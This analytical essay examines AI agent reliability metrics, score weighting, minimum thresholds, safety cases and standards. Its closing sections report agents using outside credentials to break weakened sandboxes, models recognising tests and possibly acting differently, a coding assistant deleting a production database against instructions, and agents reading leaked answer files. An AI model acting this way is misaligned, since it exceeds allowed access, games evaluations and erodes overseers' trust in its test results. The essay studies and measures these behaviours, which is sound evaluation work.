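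Rabanser and colleagues describe the metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but the formulas only partly achieve this. If an agent claims to be certain of success on every task, its Brier score equals its accuracy. Such an agent scores 0.95 at 95% accuracy, although its stated confidence is useless for finding the failures. An agent that succeeds half the time and accurately reports 50% confidence on every task scores only 0.75.

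The overall score omits safety because an average would hide severe violations, which are rare. If safety were a fourth, equally weighted component, an agent that caused catastrophic harm in 1% of tasks would lose only 0.0025 points. Rabanser and colleagues therefore want to treat any deterioration in safety as violating a hard constraint.

Their separate safety score still has the same problem, because it multiplies the rate of violations by their average severity:

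safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for low, medium or high, and only the worst violation in each task counts. An agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks scores 1 − 0.01 × 1.0, or 0.99. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, which is also 0.99. The score is 1 minus the expected loss, and its scale counts one high-severity violation as much as four low-severity ones. Reporting compliance and harm separately, with higher scores better for both, distinguishes the two agents, because the first scores 0.99 and 0 and the second scores 0.96 and 0.75.

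The severity scale is also lenient. The language model GPT-4o rates each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions describe 6 to 8 as "high", with the exposure of personal data as an example, but the formula counts these ratings as medium.

### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent handles customer service for an airline and changes bookings in a simulated database. They ran every task five times and then repeated the tests with reworded requests, injected faults and changed data formats.

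The table shows the lowest and highest results among the 15 agents, averaged over both benchmarks, as listed by Princeton University.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Action mix | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Action order | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Resources | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Environment | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Prompts | 0.76 | 0.96 |
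| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Agents chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a task in more ways. Consistency also depended on the task. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench but only 0.61 on GAIA, where the agent has far more freedom.

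**Robustness.** Most agents coped well with faults and changed formats, but rewording requests made many of them less accurate. On GAIA, the worst agent kept only 66% of its accuracy when the researchers rewrote the questions with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures better than a change of wording. But the fault test may have been easy. It injects a fault into 20% of tool calls, but in the published pseudocode the test program retries each failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent therefore has to handle an error in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

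Newer models state more realistic confidence levels on average, but they haven't consistently become better at telling their successes from their failures. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google shows both trends on GAIA. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash, calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.79, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score rose from 0.64 to 0.80, so the newer model counts as much more predictable in the overall score. But its accuracy was 79.2%, and an agent with the same accuracy that claimed 79% confidence on every task would have had a Brier score of about 0.84.

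On safety, recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but this isn't true of every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash violated a rule in 14% of τ-bench tasks, with an average severity of 0.73. Severity is scored as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, so at least 46% of the tasks with violations must have had a high-severity one.

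The main conclusion is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy over two years of new models. According to the authors' website, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. This is useful evidence that a more accurate agent isn't necessarily more reliable in every respect. But the size of the gap between the two trends depends partly on their scales. In the table, accuracy ranges over 63 percentage points and overall reliability over only 0.18. Several components start high. For example, even an agent with no idea which tasks it will fail can get a Brier score of 0.75. A rise of 0.05 in reliability may therefore be a larger improvement than it appears next to a 20-point rise in accuracy.

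### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

The τ-bench airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the corrected set, some answer keys required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbids cancelling, and some tasks involved bookings on past dates.

Errors in an answer key distort other metrics as well as accuracy. An agent that solves a task correctly and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Removing the faulty tasks raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 52.8% to 71.8% and its predictability from 0.56 to 0.78. Robustness didn't improve consistently, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 0.95 to 0.82. With only 26 tasks left, a different result on one task can change a single run's accuracy by almost four percentage points.

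The GAIA tests had different problems, which the authors fixed before the final version. Agents could open a file containing the correct answers, and many went straight to websites that host copies of the test. A missing software component also made agents fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet. This fault lowered their accuracy but could raise their consistency score, because failing all five runs of a task counts as perfect outcome consistency.

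### Limitations and two objections

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also used only one scaffold (the software that connects the model to its tools) per benchmark, and a different scaffold could produce different results. A language model judged safety, which adds errors.

They also set temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero wherever they could. This may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings people use to get the best accuracy. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't offer this setting and ran at their defaults, so comparing their consistency with that of other models isn't entirely fair.

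A more basic gap is that nobody has shown that agents with higher scores cause fewer problems in use. Rabanser and colleagues list well-known incidents, including one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and name the metrics that could have given a warning. Their claim is plausible, but they chose the metrics knowing what had gone wrong and didn't test those products before the incidents.

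They also answer two objections. One is that reliability needs no separate measurement, because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from this on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making the tasks harder. Their reply is convincing, although the objection becomes stronger well before accuracy reaches 100%. Outcome consistency can't be below 0.81 at 95% accuracy, or below 0.96 at 99%. However, accuracy on the original wording does not guarantee any level of accuracy when the wording changes.

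The other objection is that some metrics reward behaviour that users don't want. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but not much use, and an agent that can reach a solution in several ways may cope better with obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weights or leave out metrics that don't suit their purpose. This is sensible advice for a buyer, but it means the published ranking applies only to people who want equal weights. It also lets a supplier choose weights that favour its own product.

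Pan and colleagues, whose six dimensions include these four, argue that an agent behaves reliably when it recognises that it lacks support for an answer and asks a human instead. Such an agent would get no credit on GAIA, which marks an answer as correct only if it matches the key.

Newer models may behave differently from the 15 in the study. Princeton University's *HAL*, the parent leaderboard, has paused adding new models.

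### Weights, scales and compensation

*ComplAI* (De, Panchanan and Gudipudi, 2022) combines explainability, robustness, performance, fairness and sensitivity to changes in the data into a single "Trust Factor" for comparing models. It measures explainability by how few facts about a case must change to reverse the decision. If a bank's model rejects a loan, the explanation might be that the applicant needs an income of $40,000 instead of $35,000 and seven years of service instead of six. Anyone who combines this measure with fairness in one score has to decide how much weight to give simpler explanations relative to fairer decisions.

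The weights can determine which system wins. The table shows two agents from the tracker.

| Agent | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.840 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.833 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than GPT-5.5 when all attributes have equal weight. GPT-5.5 scores higher if consistency counts for less than about a quarter of the total. The differences are small enough that chance may explain some of them, but a published ranking still places one model above the other.

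The choice of benchmarks also acts as a weight. GPT-5.5 leads on τ-bench (0.89 against 0.86 overall) but trails on GAIA (0.79 against 0.82). Princeton University weights the two benchmarks equally, so each of τ-bench's 26 airline tasks counts more than six times as much as a GAIA task, though an airline could reasonably ignore GAIA.

Equal weights also don't give attributes equal influence on the ranking. Among the 15 agents, predictability ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, consistency only from 0.69 to 0.84, and robustness from 0.84 to 0.99, so most of the differences in the overall score come from predictability. A common remedy is to rescale each attribute so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. On the published figures, rescaling swaps the top two agents and moves an agent with 27.9% accuracy from 14th to 11th. But the rescaled scores depend on which agents are compared. For example,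 adding an agent with very poor robustness would shrink the differences in robustness scores between all the others.

Even defining a single metric involves choosing a scale. To compare the mix of actions in two runs, Rabanser and colleagues subtract the Jensen–Shannon divergence from 1. The formula on Princeton University's *Methodology* page subtracts the square root of the divergence. If the divergence is 0.04, the metric is 0.96 by the first formula and 0.80 by the second. This changes the overall score by almost 0.01, as much as the gap between some neighbours in the ranking.

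Averaging ranks instead of scores avoids the problem of scales, but it can make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. If we compare only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 ranks first on predictability and robustness and second on consistency, so it has the better average rank. Suppose we then add two older models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both score 0.73 on consistency, which pushes GPT-5.5 down to fourth on that attribute, but they rank behind both newer models on the other two. GPT-5.5's ranks are now 4, 1 and 1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's are 1, 2 and 2, so Gemini 3.1 Pro has the better average. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can always avoid such reversals and also place one candidate above another whenever it ranks higher on every attribute, unless the rule lets a single attribute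 decide everything.

An average also lets strength in one attribute make up for weakness in another. An agent with 0.50 for consistency and 0.95 for both predictability and robustness has a mean of 0.80, and ranks above an agent with 0.78 for all three. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, penalises uneven results more. It gives the uneven agent 0.77, which ranks it below the even one. The minimum allows no compensation, and gives the uneven agent 0.50 and the even one 0.78.

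Letting a gain in one attribute offset a loss in another is reasonable if both affect the same kind of loss and someone knows by how much. A company might calculate that inconsistent refunds cost it $10,000 a month and misunderstood requests $30,000, and then accept somewhat less consistent refunds in return for fewer misunderstandings. The overall reliability score includes no such conversion, and counts 0.01 of robustness as equal to 0.01 of consistency only because both scales run from 0 to 1.

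### Minimum thresholds

The alternative is to set a minimum for each attribute and reject any system that misses one. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an organisation could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real operation, much as an aircraft must meet certification requirements before it enters service.

Suppose a company requires at least 0.75 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.90 for robustness. Four of the 15 agents pass, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the company can choose among them by accuracy or price. GPT-5.5 fails because its consistency is too low, and greater robustness could not make up for that. Setting these thresholds, unlike choosing weights for an average, doesn't require deciding how much robustness would offset a given loss of consistency.

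Thresholds also have a weakness, because tiny differences can decide the result. The agent in fifth place has the same overall score as Gemini 3.1 Pro, to two decimals, but fails because its predictability is 0.79. With so few airline tasks, another test could easily reverse that result. A cautious company would therefore require the lower end of the confidence interval to meet the threshold, which means running more tests.

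An attribute that matters in its own right should also have a threshold. The robustness score averages three metrics, so an agent could score 1.00 for faults, 1.00 for changed formats and 0.70 for reworded requests and still reach 0.90. A company whose customers type their own requests needs a separate minimum for rewording. For safety, it needs separate limits for severe and trivial violations, because both agents described earlier would pass a minimum of 0.99 on the combined score.

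Checking a strict safety limit takes far more data than these benchmarks provide. Running 26 airline tasks five times each gives 130 runs. Even if all the runs were independent and none contained a violation, the company could be 95% confident only that violations occur in fewer than 2.3% of runs. Repeated runs of the same task are not independent, so the true upper bound is higher.

The right thresholds also depend on whether a person checks the agent's work. Rabanser and colleagues note that programmers widely use coding assistants that are not fully reliable, because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable as a system that acts alone.

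## What a score can support in a safety argument, a standard or a law

A company that has chosen minimum thresholds still has to explain why a product that meets them is safe enough. Engineers call this explanation a safety case, a written argument that a particular system is safe for a particular use in a defined environment. Dong and colleagues note that European safety engineers have used safety cases for decades, and that British regulation requires them for nuclear energy.

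A safety case combines a claim (such as "this car brakes for pedestrians at night"), evidence (such as a test result) and an argument for why the evidence justifies the claim. In the templates for autonomous systems by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), "side claims" explain why each step of the argument is valid, and any unjustified claim becomes an assumption. A robustness score is only evidence, so most of the difficulty is in justifying the side claims.

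Bloomfield and colleagues also want developers to look for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might fail. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, and a rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite. In the railway test described earlier, the lack of fog in the weather labels is an undercutting defeater for the claim that the network works in all weather, and the much worse results in artificial fog are a rebutting defeater.

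### The goal diagram of nn-dependability-kit

The diagram in nn-dependability-kit uses Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety cases. The top goal is that the network functions correctly, assuming its software and hardware have no faults. Cheng and colleagues divide this goal by phase of the network's life. The table shows where the argument uses the main metrics and tools.

| Phase | Goal | Evidence |
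|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | the data cover all operating scenarios | scenario coverage |
| Training and validation | engineers understand the network's decisions | interpretation precision, occlusion sensitivity |
| Testing | the network copes with known perturbations, such as haze | loss of confidence under each perturbation |
| Testing | the network obeys rules that engineers can state formally | proofs from a verifier |
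| Operation | the system warns of decisions unlike anything in training | monitor of neuron patterns |

The proofs are the strongest evidence in the diagram, but each one covers a narrow claim. In Cheng and colleagues' example, a network for adaptive cruise control chooses which vehicle to follow from a list with room for ten. If the camera has found only eight, the last two places are empty, and the verifier checks whether the network could choose one of them. A successful proof rules out this mistake for every permitted input, but the network could still choose the wrong vehicle from the eight.

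Other goals are much broader than their evidence. Scenario coverage counts only pairs of conditions, so even a perfect value would not show that the data cover all operating scenarios. Cheng and colleagues also don't specify what value any metric has to reach, and they describe the diagram as a basis for extensions that may be incomplete. The most important extension would be above the top goal, because a network that functions correctly is only one part of a safe car.

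### From a missed frame to an injured pedestrian

Dong and colleagues connect the network to the whole system. They consider "acceptably safe" too vague to test, so they replace it with the claim that the system meets all its safety requirements. This substitution needs a side claim that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid.

Experts find the requirements by going through the system's functions with guide words such as "no", "too little" and "too much". For emergency braking, "no" leads to the missed pedestrian and "too much" to ghost braking. Engineers then draw a fault tree for each hazard, which shows how component failures combine to cause it. At an AND gate, all the failures below must occur together, while at an OR gate any one of them is enough. The bottom of the tree includes the network's probability of misclassification per input (pmi), which covers only mistakes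 that matter for safety. Engineers can calculate upwards from the pmi to the risk of harm, or downwards from a tolerable risk to the highest tolerable pmi. If the network's pmi is above that limit, they retrain the network or improve another component.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much each step depends on assumptions. Suppose the network in a braking system like SMIRK misses the pedestrian in 2% of frames, averaged over small perturbations of many test images. The car would fail to brake in time if the network missed the pedestrian in two or more of five successive frames. Suppose also that the driver prevents nine out of ten collisions when the car fails to brake in time, and that a pedestrian steps into the car's path once in 10,000 hours of driving.

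| Step | Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| From perturbed images to frames on the road | 2% of frames missed | the images and perturbations resemble real use, the labels are right, the sample is large enough, and the car runs the tested network |
| From frames to braking | 0.38% of encounters without braking in time | misses in successive frames are independent, two misses are what it takes, and the radar and brakes work |
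| From braking to collisions | 0.038% of encounters end in a collision | the driver's failures are independent of the network's |
| From collisions to harm | one injured pedestrian in 26 million hours | the encounter rate is right, and every collision injures one pedestrian |

The two independence assumptions matter most here. If a dark coat makes the network miss the pedestrian in all five frames or in none, the car fails to brake in 2% of encounters instead of 0.38%. If the driver also overlooks exactly the pedestrians that the network misses, the AND gate gives no protection, and one pedestrian is injured every 500,000 hours. That is 52 times as many injuries as under independence, from the same 2%. The true rate probably lies between these extremes, but an engineer can't work out where from the 2% alone.

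The pmi is defined on the assumption that successive inputs are independent, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. This assumption is harmless when estimating an average over many separate scenes, but not when predicting failures across five frames of the same pedestrian. An engineer should therefore measure failures over whole sequences, as SMIRK's developers required.

Other components need the same scrutiny. Bloomfield and colleagues' template for a safety monitor has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour, and a side claim that justifies how the guards combine. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which software agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their individual failure rates would underestimate the risk that they all fail.

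Robust accuracy is harder to use in this calculation than the pmi, because it doesn't show how often the harmful perturbations occur on the road. If real perturbations always stay within the tested set, an engineer can turn a robust accuracy of 90% into an upper limit of 10% on the share of frames missed. This bound is valid but usually far too pessimistic to show that a car is safe.

The fault tree doesn't determine how much risk is tolerable. Dong and colleagues list several principles that regulators already use to decide this. British law often requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which depends on the cost of reducing it further. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. Dong and colleagues consider average human performance the most promising benchmark for many machine-learning systems.

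### What standards and the law require

Four official texts illustrate how differently such requirements can work.

| Text | What it sets |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | numerical limits on dangerous failures |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | methods for assessing robustness |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | a process for building a safety argument |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | a duty to reach an "appropriate" level and declare it |

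IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. It sets separate limits for systems that act only occasionally and for systems in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
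| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The emergency brake in the example acts less than once a year, so the middle column applies. Its failure rate would be 0.38%, within level 2, if misses in successive frames were independent, and 2%, within level 1, if they were perfectly correlated.

But an engineer can't simply look up a network's pmi in this table. Engineers calculate these probabilities for random hardware faults, such as a worn-out component. For software, the 2010 edition instead prescribes development and checking techniques that become stricter at each level, because a software fault is a design mistake that produces the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. A network's misclassifications are much closer to software faults than to random hardware faults. The table's probabilities are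 still useful as targets for the whole safety function if the argument also covers how the network was built.

ISO/IEC 24029 deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessment. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to select and apply formal methods to prove properties such as stability, meaning that the output stays the same throughout a chosen region of inputs. Neither part sets a pass mark for robust accuracy or a perturbation size that every network must withstand. Two developers could follow the same method, choose different regions and get results that aren't comparable.

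ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full international standard. Dong and colleagues wrote in 2022 that existing safety standards could not be applied to systems with machine learning, and ISO/PAS 8800 partly fills that gap. It gives guidance on deriving safety requirements, judging the data, limiting the effects of failures and assembling the evidence into a safety argument for the vehicle. It sets no universal limit for misclassification, so the manufacturer has to derive a limit from the vehicle's hazards.

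Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but it sets no figure for any of the three. It also requires the instructions for use to give accuracy figures, and Article 13 requires them to give the robustness level against which the supplier tested the system and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. A supplier who honestly declares poor robustness would still break the law if the level was not appropriate, so someone has to decide what "appropriate" means for each product.

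The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as lifts. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 15 does not directly apply to the pedestrian detector, because the Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle approval laws. The Commission must, however, take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

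### When a threshold helps

A fixed threshold makes decisions easier to check, because two inspectors with the same results will reach the same verdict and a developer can't quietly relax it after a disappointing test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticises the lack of such a threshold in Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI model released in November 2026. In one test of biological risk, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached the next risk level. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what result would have changed the decision.

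However, a threshold on a measure only weakly related to harm can create false confidence. The "advanced" night-time rating of the Honda that did not respond to reflective strips was consistent and checkable, but it still misled buyers about how the car would respond to roadworkers. A threshold for robust accuracy under small pixel changes could mislead them even more, because that measure is less closely linked to collisions than a braking test is.

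Such a threshold is more useful for rejecting a network than for accepting one. If pixel attacks are a realistic threat, a network that fails the test has a known weakness that the developer must fix or guard against, but passing removes only one objection to the safety claim. A binding threshold is best applied to a measure close to the harm, such as the share of encounters in which the whole car fails to brake, even though that costs more to measure.

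### A test that the model may recognise

Unlike a network that classifies pedestrians, a frontier AI model may be able to distinguish a test from real use. The safety argument must therefore also assume that the model behaves in the test as it would in use.

Developers often run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). These figures probably come from Siren, a test that gives models routine tasks and places something outside the sandbox that would help to complete them (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape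 with Siren*).

The result depends heavily on what counts as a failure. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misaligned behaviour far less often than earlier models. If the 3.1% is the rate of that misaligned behaviour, counting every case of reaching outside the sandbox as a failure would multiply the figure by about six to eleven.

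The 3.1% is good evidence that the model sometimes behaves this way, and does so much less often than Mythos 5 under the same conditions. The difference from Opus 5.5 is too small to matter. The figure doesn't estimate how often the model would do this in real use, because the scenarios are intentionally tempting and don't follow an operational profile. Real sandboxes may also have better protection. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures during deployment reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%.

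Test awareness makes the figure harder to interpret. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic accepts that this makes its real behaviour harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a separate set of audits in which researchers examined the model's internal states as well as its answers. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, a judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

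A simple calculation shows why this matters. If the model suspects a test in a share a of scenarios, then

rate when it suspects nothing ≤ 3.1% / (1 − a)

The rate of misbehaviour when the model does not suspect a test is at its upper limit if the model never misbehaves when it does suspect one. That limit is 5.4% if the model suspects a test in 43% of cases, as in the audits, and 31% if it does so in 90% of cases. A low overall rate of misbehaviour is therefore weaker evidence when the model recognises tests more often.

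Suspicion alone probably doesn't explain the improvement since Mythos 5. If Mythos 5.2 still misbehaved in 39% of the scenarios where it suspected nothing, it would have to be suspicious and behave perfectly in 92% of all scenarios to bring the total down to 3.1%. It was suspicious in only 43% of the audits, although a tempting sandbox may arouse more suspicion than an average audit.

The test could also overstate the danger, because a model that thinks a scenario is artificial might take more liberties if it expects no real harm. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. One way to measure it would be to run the same scenarios with and without clues that they are tests. Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being observed. If such experiments showed that it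 did, frequent suspicion of being tested would matter much less.

Anthropic's wider argument has the form of a safety case, but expresses its conclusions mostly in words. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains eight main claims, including that unknown, severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support this one. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, the training process and the alignment assessment. Each supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" assumes that they don't all fail for the same reason, much as multiplying probabilities at an AND gate does. Test awareness could weaken at least two of them, because the alignment assessment and the record of earlier models both depend partly on tests. The report's listed limitations include the possibility that test awareness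 is more common than Anthropic believes.

In an earlier risk report, on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic stated openly that it did not believe the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. This related assumption is unusually important because, if it were false, better scores could reflect better deception.

Incidents can also change the conclusion even if no score changes. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.
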